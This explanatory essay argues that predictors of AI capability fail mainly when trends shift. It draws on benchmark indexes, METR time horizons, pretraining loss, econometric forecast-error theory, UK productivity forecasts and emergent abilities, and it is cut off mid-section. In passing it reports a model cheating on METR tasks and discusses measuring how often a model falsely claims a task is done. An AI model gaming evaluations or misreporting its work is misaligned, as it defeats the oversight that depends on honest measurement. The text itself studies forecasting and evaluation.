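# Why Predictors of AI System Behaviour May Fail When Capabilities Jump

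## What is predicted about AI systems, and from what

Most decisions about building, releasing and regulating AI systems depend partly on forecasts of what those systems will do. A developer planning a large training run wants to know how capable the model will be before paying for it. An evaluator who has tested a model for two weeks must predict how it will behave with millions of users. Both rely on a predictor, meaning any rule that turns past observations of AI systems into a forecast about a later system or a new setting. Some predictors are elaborate statistical models, but many amount to a straight line through the points on a chart.

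Companies have tied safety commitments to the measurements behind these forecasts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) points out that many developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models have committed to choosing their risk mitigations according to measured capabilities. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed that developers share a measure of how well their models predict text and use it to set common safety standards. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, his counterpart at Anthropic, Kaplan (2026), describes the plan, under which each company would stop at an agreed limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. Such a limit helps only if the companies can predict, at least roughly, what a model at the limit will be able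 to do.

### Two stages of training

Most of these systems are large language models, which produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers train them in two main stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text, which produces a base model. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Raschka (2026) writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining supplies knowledge and later training gives the model access to it. The harness, the software that surrounds a model and connects it to tools, lets the model apply what it knows.

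Reinforcement learning works most easily where a program can check the answer, as with a mathematics problem or a piece of code. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this variant reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This method produced reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) recounts that researchers had already improved models' answers by prompting them to think "step-by-step". Reinforcement learning was then used to train models to do this. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, dates OpenAI's first convincing results to mid-2023. The company released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

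The Chinese company DeepSeek published its training method. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since revised), DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, rewarding correct answers and adherence to a set format. The resulting model reasoned well, but its output mixed English with Chinese and was hard to read. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo et al., 2025) describes a second version built to address these problems. DeepSeek first trained the base model on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning, then resumed reinforcement learning.

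### What evaluators measure

The simplest quantity people predict is a benchmark score. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking them, and a model that solves 120 problems out of 200 scores 60%. The essay *a benchmark is a sensor* explains that if all the questions are about equally hard, the test separates models whose ability is near that level and hardly any others. Questions of widely varying difficulty can separate models across a wider range of ability, but the results are noisy if there are few questions at each level. Once the best models score close to 100%, the benchmark can no longer rank them.

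The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to get around that ceiling. The research organisation Epoch AI merges scores from 41 benchmarks into a single scale, using a method that Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out. The method resembles item response theory, which educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, and the expected score is

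expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability C equals the benchmark's difficulty D should score 50%. The slope α sets how quickly the score changes with capability around that point. Epoch AI illustrates this with two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which have the same difficulty (145.4) but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. For a model with a capability of 140, α(C − D) on WeirdML is 0.08 × (−5.4), or about −0.43, and the formula gives a score of 39%.

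| Benchmark | Expected score at ECI 140 | At ECI 145 | At ECI 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeirdML (slope 0.08) | 39% | 49% | 59% |
| ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) | 25% | 48% | 72% |

The same ten-point gain in capability adds 20 percentage points on one benchmark and 47 on the other.

ECI points have no natural unit, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The calculation uses only benchmark scores, not release dates or computing power, so a steady rise over the years comes from the scores and isn't built into the method. Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI, with hundreds of mostly private benchmarks. The reference entry *Epoch AI* notes that the two indexes have too little data in common for anyone to compare their scores directly.

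A second general measure, the 50% time horizon, expresses capability in human working time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, pays skilled professionals to do tasks and records how long they take. Kwa and colleagues give the examples of picking out the shell script from four file names (3 seconds), writing a program that converts data from one format to another (56 minutes), and speeding up a financial testing tool by writing specialised code for graphics chips (8 hours). An AI model then attempts the same tasks. METR fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time, and the horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

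METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5's 50% time horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. This is how long human experts take on tasks that GPT-5 is predicted to complete half the time. AI agents usually finish much faster than people. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and results on individual tasks vary. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

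The figure also depends on the choice of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that when METR enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks, its estimate for the same GPT-5 model rose from 138 to 214 minutes, with a confidence interval from 117 to 480. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with this collection.

Pretraining loss measures only the base model. Raschka explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and it does the same for every other token based on the words before it. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. A probability of 0.5 gives 0.69 and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30, so a lower loss means better prediction. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports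 that, on a test set drawn from its own code, OpenAI measured a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. The typical probability (the geometric mean) assigned to the correct next token therefore rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%.

Loss doesn't capture what reinforcement learning adds. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3, which had roughly the same loss but a capability score of 149 against GPT-4o's 127. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss hardly moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while the ECI rose from 126 to 153 in Epoch AI's data. Anyone who watched only loss from 2023 to 2025 would have missed most of the gains in capability, though Raschka is struck by how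 well loss tracks real-world performance, and that may be right for the models of 2026. Mowshowitz adds that loss is hard to compare between companies because they split text into tokens differently and use different data.

The remaining quantity is how often a model behaves in a particular way. Suppose testers run 1,000 conversations and find three in which the model lies about having finished a task. The observed rate is 0.3%, and if it held in use, a million conversations would contain about 3,000 such lies. Even if the testers found none, the true rate could still be 0.3%, because a behaviour with that rate would not appear in 1,000 independent trials about one time in twenty.

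Someone also has to decide what qualifies for the count, and that decision can affect the measurement of capability. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of METR's tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the model's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement.

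### Three directions in which a predictor extends the data

A predictor over time extrapolates the record of past releases to a later date. Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and stood at around 50 minutes in early 2025. A working month is 167 hours, about 200 times as long, so reaching it takes between seven and eight doublings. At seven months each, that would take roughly four and a half years, until the second half of 2029. The paper gives a range from late 2028 to early 2031 and warns that the growth rate may change. The calculation uses time as a proxy for everything that makes models better, including more computing power, better methods and more data.

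A predictor over scale uses one of those causes directly. Researchers train several small models, fit a curve relating the result to model size or computing power, and read off the value for a model too expensive to train as an experiment. For example, if models trained with 1, 10 and 100 units of computing power reach losses of 1.20, 1.08 and 0.97, each tenfold increase has cut the loss by about a tenth, so the curve gives about 0.87 for 1,000 units. Developers rely on such curves to plan large runs, and Kaplan notes that loss can in turn be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Outsiders often cannot check these forecasts. OpenAI, for example, plotted its losses against dates, and Raschka would still like to see them plotted against training compute.

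*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways to forecast how well AI agents (models that act through tools over many steps) would do on benchmarks. Some methods predicted the score directly from release date or computing power. Others first forecast a measure of general ability and derived the score from that. The researchers evaluated the methods by backtesting, which means using only the earlier models' results to predict how later models scored.

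The last direction is across circumstances, from tests to real use or from one model to the next, and it has no obvious axis to plot. METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole. The human times used for comparison also vary depending on who does the work. On METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix a problem as the people who maintained the code. They also found that models improved at a similar pace on messier and less messy tasks, which is more encouraging for this sort of prediction.

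Performance is harder to predict on tasks that call for judgement. METR added several such tasks in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Success on tasks with checkable results would have been a poor predictor of that outcome.

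### How the past enters a forecast

A few statistical terms help describe what all these predictors assume. Suppose five successive versions of a model score 61, 59, 60, 62 and 58 on a benchmark. Their average is 60. Their variance, the average squared distance from 60, is only 2 because the scores stay close together. There is no trend, since the scores neither rise nor fall steadily. A forecaster would reasonably expect the sixth version to score within a few points of 60.

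Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the ECI scores of 13 reasoning models, each of which had the highest score when it came out, and found a rise of 14 points a year. The last of them, Claude Fable 5, came out on 9 June 2026. That date is the forecast origin, the point where the data end and the forecast begins. (For a predictor over scale rather than time, the origin is the largest model in the data.) Extended to 1 January 2027, the line reaches 170, with a 90% prediction interval from 166 to 176. Epoch AI derives the width of that interval from the uncertainty in the scores and from how far past models lay from the line. The interval therefore allows for errors of the size already seen, assuming that the next model follows the same trend.

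A structural break is a change in the process that generates the data, so that assumption no longer holds. The break may change the average level (a location shift) or the rate of growth (a trend shift). OpenAI's loss figures appear to show a clear trend shift. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two joined lines to the company's data and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Extending the old line from February would have given a drop of less than 0.02 over the next nine months, but on the new line the drop was nearly 0.12. The shape of the curve is somewhat uncertain because OpenAI's test set is small. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely.

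Errors of this kind matter most when safety depends on the forecast. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If the argument relies on what a model cannot yet do, or on how rarely it misbehaved in tests, it uses that evidence as a predictor of how the model will behave, and the argument can fail if the prediction is wrong.

Before February 2026, it was hard to predict what came next from the slow trend in OpenAI's losses. A predictor can fit every past observation and still fail on the next model. What kind of change makes it fail?

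## Location shifts as the main cause of forecast failure

Economists have also had to ask why their predictors fail. Eurozone inflation stood at 9.2% at the end of 2022, according to Economics Observatory's *Why can economic forecasts go wrong?*, although a year earlier the European Central Bank had expected only 3.2%. Errors like this are examples of forecast failure, in which forecasts turn out much worse than the model's fit to past data led people to expect.

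For a long time these failures were a puzzle. Hendry (2005), in *Unpredictability and the Foundations of Economic Forecasting*, notes that econometric models (statistical models of the economy) have often forecast less accurately than simple rules that repeat the latest figure, even though the models contain information about causes, such as the effect of interest rates on spending. Traditional theory could not explain why, because it assumed that the model described the economy well and that the economy would keep working in the same way.

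In the late 1990s, the econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry dropped both assumptions. They assumed instead that every model is wrong in ways its builders don't know about, and that economies sometimes change abruptly. They then worked out which mistakes in a model and which changes in the economy would produce large, repeated forecast errors, and found that most of them would not. *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts* (Clements and Hendry, 2010) calls unanticipated location shifts "the key culprit".

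### Why a wrong model can forecast well

Suppose a town uses 50 units of electricity on an average day. Each degree colder than usual adds 2 units, and each degree warmer subtracts 2. A forecaster who knows nothing about temperature predicts 50 every day. When it is three degrees colder than usual, the town uses 56 units and the forecast is 6 too low, and when it is three degrees warmer, the forecast is 6 too high.

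This model leaves out the main reason electricity use varies, but this doesn't cause forecast failure. Cold and warm days balance out, so the errors average zero. The errors were also just as large in the past data, so the forecaster already knows to expect errors of about 6.

The general version is

y = θ + β₁(z₁ − κ₁) + β₂(z₂ − κ₂) + … + ε

Here y is the quantity to forecast and θ is its mean. Each z is an influence such as temperature, κ is its mean, and β is the size of its effect. The random error, ε, has a mean of zero. Each bracket also has a mean of zero, because κ is the mean of z. A forecaster who leaves out z₂ therefore makes larger errors, but the forecasts are still right on average.

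Hendry and Mizon prove in *Unpredictability in Economic Analysis, Econometric Modeling and Forecasting* that predictions based on any part of the relevant information are less accurate but remain unbiased, provided the process stays the same. Estimating θ and the β's from limited data similarly adds some uncertainty but does not usually cause failure.

A good forecasting record is therefore weak evidence that a model is right. The electricity forecasts could do well for years and then go wrong as soon as the climate warmed, even though the model had been just as incomplete all along.

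### What happens when the mean moves

Now suppose that the forecaster has a complete and exactly correct model. It still contains the number θ. If the mean moves to θ* after the data end, outcomes will average θ* while the forecasts go on averaging θ. The average error, taking the outcome minus the forecast, is

θ* − θ

If the town's average use falls from 50 to 44, the forecasts will be 6 units too high on average until somebody changes the model, however accurate they were before the fall.

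Other changes do much less harm. Suppose households switch to electric heating, so that each degree of cold adds 4 units rather than 2, but better insulation and appliances keep average use at 50. On a day three degrees colder than usual, the old model predicts 56 and the town uses 62. On a day three degrees warmer than usual, the model predicts 44 and the town uses 38. The errors are larger than before, but they still cancel out. Even if every β and every κ changed, the forecasts would be right on average as long as θ stayed the same.

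The errors cancel only if there are both cold and warm days. During a long cold spell, the old model's forecasts would be too low every day.

The same algebra covers trend shifts. If a series has grown by g a year on average and the rate changes to g*, forecasts of growth will miss by g* − g. Errors in forecasts of the level increase with the horizon, because the differences in growth accumulate. For example, a series that starts at 100 and grows by 2% a year reaches 110.4 after five years. If growth has fallen to 0.5%, it reaches only 102.5, and the five-year forecast misses by nearly 8. By contrast, Hendry and Mizon point out that a single jump in growth, unless it quickly reverses, leaves the series at a permanently different level, which is a location shift.

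### Sources of forecast error

Clements and Hendry identify seven sources of forecast error and group them by whether the errors average zero. The table below applies their taxonomy to the town's electricity.

| Source of error | Example | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| The mean or trend changes after the forecast origin | Average use falls from 50 to 44 | Repeated errors in one direction |
| Other coefficients change after the forecast origin | Use becomes more sensitive to temperature | Usually just noisier forecasts |
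| The model has the wrong mean or trend for the past | The forecaster averages together data from before and after an old shift | Repeated errors in one direction |
| The model is wrong in other ways | The forecaster leaves out temperature | Usually just noisier forecasts |
| The data contain mistakes, especially at the forecast origin | A faulty meter shows 60 when use is 50 | Can push forecasts in one direction |
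| The forecaster has to estimate the coefficients | Only 20 days of data exist | Mostly noisier forecasts |
| Unpredictable events occur | A factory closes for a day | Noisier forecasts |

In *A General Forecast-error Taxonomy*, Hendry (2000) had similarly concluded, without assuming any particular kind of model, that shifts in means and trends were a major cause of repeated forecast failure and that the other sources seemed to pose fewer problems.

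The breaks that damage forecasts most are also the easiest to detect afterwards, because they push the errors in the same direction. A change in some other coefficient may barely affect the forecasts but can still matter for other purposes. For example, a government that uses an outdated coefficient to estimate the effect of a tax cut may choose the wrong policy.

### Why forecasts keep returning to the old level

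A shift does lasting harm because most econometric forecasting models assume that a series will return to some long-run level. Economists call these equilibrium-correction models. Hendry (2017), in *Imperfect Knowledge, Unpredictability and the Failures of Modern Macroeconomics*, counts most econometric forecasting systems among them. The simplest version is

forecast = θ + ρ(y − θ)

where y is the latest value and ρ is the share of the gap that remains one period later. With θ at 50 and ρ at 0.5, the model closes half of any gap between the series and 50.

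Suppose the true mean now moves to 60 and the forecaster keeps the old model. Leaving out random errors, this is what happens:

| Period after the shift | Outcome | Forecast made one period earlier | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 50 | 5 |
| 2 | 57.5 | 52.5 | 5 |
| 3 | 58.75 | 53.75 | 5 |
| Once the series has settled | 60 | 55 | 5 |

The error is (1 − ρ)(θ* − θ) = 0.5 × 10 = 5 in every period. New data raise the forecasts but never remove the error, because in this model any value above 50 is a temporary departure from 50.

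Forecasts further ahead are worse. With the series settled at 60, the model gives 55 for the next period, then 52.5, then 51.25. The errors grow from 5 to 7.5 to 8.75, and approach 10, the full size of the shift, as the horizon lengthens. A plot of each new set of forecasts would show every line sloping back down towards 50 while the series stayed at 60.

A change in the speed of adjustment causes no systematic forecast error if the mean stays at 50. Suppose the process used to close half of any gap and now closes only a fifth. With the series at 50 there is no gap to close, so the old model correctly forecasts 50. At 54, it forecasts 52 and the outcome averages 53.2, so the forecast is 1.2 too low. At 46, it forecasts 48 and the outcome averages 46.8, so the forecast is 1.2 too high. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2024), in *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts*, suggest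 testing the theory by checking that a change in speed alone produces no systematic error.

In practice the speed and the mean may well move together. The same model can be written as

y = γ + ρ × (previous y) + ε

and its long-run mean is then γ/(1 − ρ). With γ at 25 and ρ at 0.5, the mean is 50. If ρ rises to 0.6 and γ stays at 25, the mean goes up to 62.5. Castle and colleagues call this an induced shift, as opposed to a direct shift, in which γ itself changes. For the mean to stay at 50 when ρ rises to 0.8, γ would have to fall to exactly 10 at the same time. The harmless case may therefore be fairly rare, unless something holds the series to a fixed level.

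### The UK productivity forecasts

The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) has produced the government's official economic forecasts since 2010, and one of the most important is for labour productivity, or output per hour worked. Productivity grew by an average of 2.2% a year in the decade before the 2008 financial crisis. In the decade after it, growth averaged 0.5%, according to *Trend setters* (Christensen and Thwaites, 2025). The OBR nevertheless kept forecasting that growth would soon pick up. Economics Observatory calls a chart of these forecasts a "hedgehog graph", because they stick out above the actual figures like spines.

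The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2017) explains that the OBR had expected the causes of weak productivity growth to be temporary, and growth to return to its historical average as they faded. At first it seemed plausible that firms were holding on to workers they didn't need, but then firms began hiring. Later the OBR put more weight on damaged banks, which might have slowed the movement of resources to more productive businesses, but productivity stayed weak even after the banks recovered. Productivity growth reached 1.5% over 2016, but this proved "yet another false dawn". By then, productivity had grown by an average of just 0.2% a year over five years.

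The OBR lowered its assumption slowly. In March 2017 it expected trend growth to reach 1.8% by 2021. That November it took 0.6 percentage points off growth in the final year of the forecast, and in March 2020 it took off another 0.1. In March 2025 it still assumed that growth would rise to about 1.25%, although Christensen and Thwaites put the average since the pandemic at 0.1%. Moore's *OBR Cuts UK GDP And Productivity Growth Forecast* reports that in November 2025 the OBR cut its forecast of trend growth again, to 0.7% in 2026, rising to 1.0% in 2030. Christensen and Thwaites estimate that lowering the assumption by just 0.2 percentage points would leave the public finances £14 billion short in 2029–30.

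At first, forecasters could reasonably expect a recovery. OBR research on the past two and a half centuries describes earlier periods, including one in the late nineteenth century, when productivity growth was only temporarily depressed. A forecaster in 2011 could not have known that this slowdown would last.

By 2017 that defence was much weaker. In *Improving Forecasting Accuracy at the OBR*, Castle, Hendry and Martinez (2026) told a parliamentary committee that the forecasts had ignored a trend shift for many years. They traced the errors to equilibrium correction, using a one-equation model like the one above as a simplified version of the OBR's much larger system. The problem is harder to fix in a large system because a shift can alter many equations, and it may take years to find out which. An earlier comparison in *Smooth robust multi-horizon forecasts* (Martinez, Castle and Hendry,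 2022) used a robust device that estimates growth from recent data. According to Economics Observatory, the device's typical error was 1.21 index points, compared with 3.63 for the OBR.

The miniature leaves out the adjustments people make to the OBR's forecasts. Christensen and Thwaites describe trend productivity growth as a judgement, so we can't tell from the record how much of the error came from the equations and how much from the forecasters' own belief in a recovery. But the OBR notes that the US Congressional Budget Office, the International Monetary Fund and the OECD had made similar downward revisions. Since several forecasters made the same mistake, a flaw peculiar to the OBR's model seems an unlikely explanation, and a change in the trend fits better.

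### Why some surprises repeat

A large forecast error can occur even when nothing has shifted. Hendry and Mizon distinguish three ways an outcome can be unpredictable, and the Oxford Martin School illustrates them with dice.

Intrinsic unpredictability is the ordinary variation of a process whose probabilities are known. For example, three sixes in a row on a fair die should come up about once in 216 tries, but no one can say when. Ten sixes in a row should come up about once in 60 million tries. Hendry and Mizon call this instance unpredictability, where extreme outcomes are possible but no one knows when the next will occur or how large it will be. Such events are often called "black swans".

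Extrinsic unpredictability arises when probabilities change without warning, as they do in a location shift. If a cheat at dice uses a hidden magnet to make sixes more likely, then switches it off for your turn, your odds of throwing a six are lower than the cheat's were.

The values that come next help distinguish an extreme draw from a shift in the mean. Suppose a series has varied around 50 with a standard deviation of 1 (a measure of its usual distance from the mean), and the latest value is 60. If this was an extreme draw, the next value will probably be close to 50 again. If the mean has moved to 60, the next few values will probably be near 60. Whatever the shape of the distribution, a value at least 10 standard deviations from the mean has a probability of at most 1%, so two independent ones in a row have a probability of at most one in 10,000. In the 2008 financial crisis, investment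 managers complained of several successive events that were many standard deviations from the past average. Hendry thinks a shift is the likely explanation, because a run of independent extreme draws would be so improbable.

The forecaster who has just seen the first 60 can't tell which it is. Economists can often account for a shift once it has happened, at worst by adding a term to the model that switches on at the right date. That repairs the fit to past data, but it may not help forecast the next shift.

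### Harm from older shifts

Clements and Hendry concentrated on shifts at or near the forecast origin, and assumed that modellers had already dealt with older ones. A strange result for UK output during the pandemic led Castle, Doornik and Hendry to look at older shifts. They fitted a simple model to monthly data for 2019 and 2020, then used it to forecast from January 2021 to June 2022. The model described the lockdowns very poorly but forecast well. They then let an algorithm add seven terms to capture the sudden falls and recoveries. The new version fitted the past closely but forecast very poorly.

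One reason an old shift can still cause forecast errors is that the series may still be moving toward its new mean. Suppose the mean rises from 50 to 60, and the process, which used to close half of any gap each period, now closes only a tenth. After six periods the series has reached about 54.7, and its next value will average 55.2. A forecaster who knows the new mean is 60 but still assumes the old speed will predict 57.3. Assuming the wrong speed didn't bias forecasts when the series was at its mean, but it makes every forecast too high while the series is still rising.

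Past shifts also distort the estimates. If half of the data come from before the shift and half from after it, their average will be about 55, and the model will pull its forecasts towards a level that was not the mean of either period.

A model that ignores the shift can avoid some of this by accident. Fitting it to data with an unexplained jump tends to push the estimate of ρ towards 1. When ρ equals 1, the forecast repeats the latest value instead of returning to the old mean. This could explain why the simple model of UK output forecast so well. The more complex version allowed the level to change but not the speed of adjustment, and Castle and colleagues found that forecasts can improve markedly when the model allows for both. They also mention that overfitting or bad luck may explain the poor forecasts. These explanations are hard to rule out with only 24 months of data, but a model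 that describes the last break well may still forecast poorly after it.

### How far do location shifts explain large errors?

The evidence comes mainly from macroeconomics, and much of it from Hendry and his co-authors. Hendry reports breaks in UK output data in roughly 15% of years since 1880. His later paper finds marked shifts in annual UK population growth and large changes in carbon dioxide emissions per person. These examples show that shifts are common outside economics, but not that they are the main reason forecasts fail there. Much less data is available for AI. Epoch AI's trend for its capabilities index, for example, is based on 13 models.

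Forecasters sometimes give a different account of their errors. In March 2023 the OBR forecast that the government would borrow £85 billion in 2024–25, and it borrowed £152 billion. The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) attributes much of the gap to higher energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine. The direct effect on inflation was close to what the OBR had expected, but the knock-on effects, especially through wages, were much larger than expected. The government also decided in autumn 2024 to spend more, and the OBR's forecasts assume by design that stated policy will not change.

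Underestimating the knock-on effects was a mistake about a coefficient. Such a mistake only makes forecasts noisier while the influence varies around its usual average, because the errors cancel out. Energy prices were far above their average, the equivalent of a long cold spell in the electricity example, so the errors did not cancel. The shift in energy prices and the misjudged coefficient probably produced the forecast error together, so a location shift is only part of the explanation.

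Mistakes in the latest data are a separate problem, but at first they look just like a shift. Official figures showed UK productivity falling by 0.5% in the year to the second quarter of 2025. Christensen and Thwaites thought the figures for hours worked were wrong. Using their own estimates of employment, which rely heavily on tax records, they put productivity growth at 1.6%. If they were right, a forecaster who extended the official figure would have started from a growth rate 2.1 percentage points too low.

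Forecasters should adjust to a shift but not to a data error. If the town's meter jumps from 50 to 60 because average use has risen, the forecaster should raise the forecast to 60. If the meter is faulty and average use is still 50, raising the forecast creates an error of 10. Hendry warns that treating a data mistake as a shift could cause systematic errors in later periods. An unsuitable model can also produce apparent breaks that never happened, for instance if the forecaster fits a single straight-line relationship to an economy that switches back and forth between two states. Forecasters can usually tell from later data whether a shift occurred, but often only after the forecast is due.

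A more basic objection is that people can attribute almost any miss to a location shift once they know the outcome. Clements and Hendry accept that whether a break occurs depends as much on the model as on the process. If a model already contains a term that changes at the right moment, it has no break because its coefficients stay constant. Economics Observatory goes further and counts bad data at the forecast origin, and wrong forecasts of outside variables such as oil prices, as location shifts relative to the model. Such a broad definition makes the theory hard to refute. If forecasts keep missing in the same direction, the average outcome must differ from the average forecast, and calling that difference a shift doesn't explain it.

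Hendry's example of the mid-1970s oil crisis shows that including the relevant variable may not prevent forecast failure. Models without oil prices would have got inflation wrong, but so would models that included them, unless they could forecast the crisis. Adding a model of oil supply would only have moved the problem to that model, because there would still have been an unexpected jump somewhere.

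The location-shift theory predicts which methods will do well, and when, before anyone sees the results. No standard method should avoid the first miss after an unexpected shift. After that, an equilibrium-correction model should keep missing in the same direction, while a robust device should recover. If there has been no shift, the robust device should do worse because it reacts to noise. UK data from the 2008 recession fit this pattern, since robust devices improved forecasts of output growth, which had shifted, but not of unemployment, which had not. Hendry also predicts that growth forecasts should eventually recover by themselves, whereas forecasts of the level should recover only after someone adjusts or re-estimates the model.

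These predictions could have turned out to be wrong, so the theory does more than label past mistakes. But applying it fairly requires some evidence of a shift other than the forecast error it is meant to explain. UK productivity growth has stayed low for well over a decade, which is ample evidence. When a surprisingly capable AI model first appears, it is a single unexpected result, and there is usually no other evidence of a shift yet.

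## Sudden gains with scale, and jumps produced by the measure

When a larger model suddenly succeeds at a task that smaller models failed, researchers can sometimes investigate straight away by marking the same answers under a different rule or retraining the model from a different random start. Researchers who did this found that some jumps come from the marking and others from an abrupt change inside the model.

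### Emergent abilities

Jason Wei and colleagues (2022) drew attention to these jumps in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. For example, on arithmetic problems that included three-digit addition and two-digit multiplication, the smaller GPT-3 models scored close to zero, but scores rose sharply at 13 billion parameters (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts). On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models with up to about 10 billion parameters did little better than guessing, while models with 70 billion to 280 billion did much better.

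A predictor that extrapolated from smaller models would have failed badly on the arithmetic problems, because a line through their scores stays near zero. Wei and colleagues noted that the scoring method might partly explain the jump. If a test accepts only an exact match, a model's answers can get closer to the right one without earning any points. They doubted that this was the whole explanation, since multiple-choice tests showed jumps too.

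Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo (2023) thought scoring explained much more. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, they examined the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks. More than 92% of them appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. When the researchers gave GPT-3 models partial credit for arithmetic, based on how many tokens were wrong, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also deliberately created "emergent" abilities in image models by choosing an all-or-nothing score.

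### When every token has to be right

Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns a point only if all ten are correct. If a model gets each token right with probability q, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability q¹⁰.

| Accuracy per token | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

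When accuracy per token rises from 0.80 to 0.99, an increase of less than a quarter, the score rises more than eightfold. A model that gets half of its tokens right would usually score zero on a test of 200 questions, as would a model with no ability at the task.

A forecaster can deal with this by predicting accuracy per token first, then calculating the score on complete answers. If the share of wrong tokens halves with each new model, from 80% to 40% to 20%, the scores on complete answers are 0.00, 0.01 and 0.11. A forecaster who adds the latest gain again predicts 0.21 for the next model. One who halves the share of wrong tokens again gets 10%, which gives the correct score of 0.35. The first forecast fails even though the process has not changed, so a predictor can fail without a structural break.

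How much of a real jump can this arithmetic explain? Yue, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models*, measured how often the correct next token was the model's first choice, using 24 models from four families. This accuracy, q, followed a power law in the number of parameters, S:

−ln(q) ∝ S^(−α)

They argue that the chance of getting N tokens right in a row, q^N, must then follow an S-shaped curve, which rises more sharply for longer answers.

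The rise is likely to be much gentler, because they themselves found α to be less than 0.1. Even at 0.1, a model ten times larger reduces −ln(q) by only about a fifth. Raising q from 0.80 to 0.99 means reducing −ln(q) from 0.223 to 0.010, which would take a model more than ten trillion times larger. A longer answer moves the curve to the right on the logarithmic axis that researchers normally use for model size, without making it steeper. All-or-nothing marking can therefore produce a sudden jump only if accuracy on the task improves much faster than accuracy on ordinary text.

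That may well happen in arithmetic, where learning one procedure can correct many tokens. But then the errors are no longer independent. A model that has learned to carry digits tends to get the whole sum right, and one that hasn't tends to make several mistakes in the same answer. For a given accuracy per token, clustered errors leave more answers completely correct, so the table exaggerates the effect of the marking.

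A jump produced by the measure may still matter in practice. A bank account number with nine correct digits out of ten is useless, and a program with one wrong token may not run. For someone who needs working programs, the improvement from 11% to 90% is real, and partial credit would hide it. An evaluator who wants to know when a model will become useful or dangerous has to forecast the rate of complete successes. Partial credit is still useful as an early warning, because it can show progress while that rate is close to zero.

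### Training runs that succeed or fail by chance

Schaeffer and his co-authors accepted that some jumps might be real and encouraged researchers to look for them inside the models, according to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025). Two later studies support the possibility of real jumps, and both found that chance plays a part.

Training begins from random values set by a number called the seed, so two models with the same design and data can turn out differently. Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared models of the same size trained from different seeds. On many tasks, a model either solved the task reliably or failed it entirely, and larger models were more likely to succeed.

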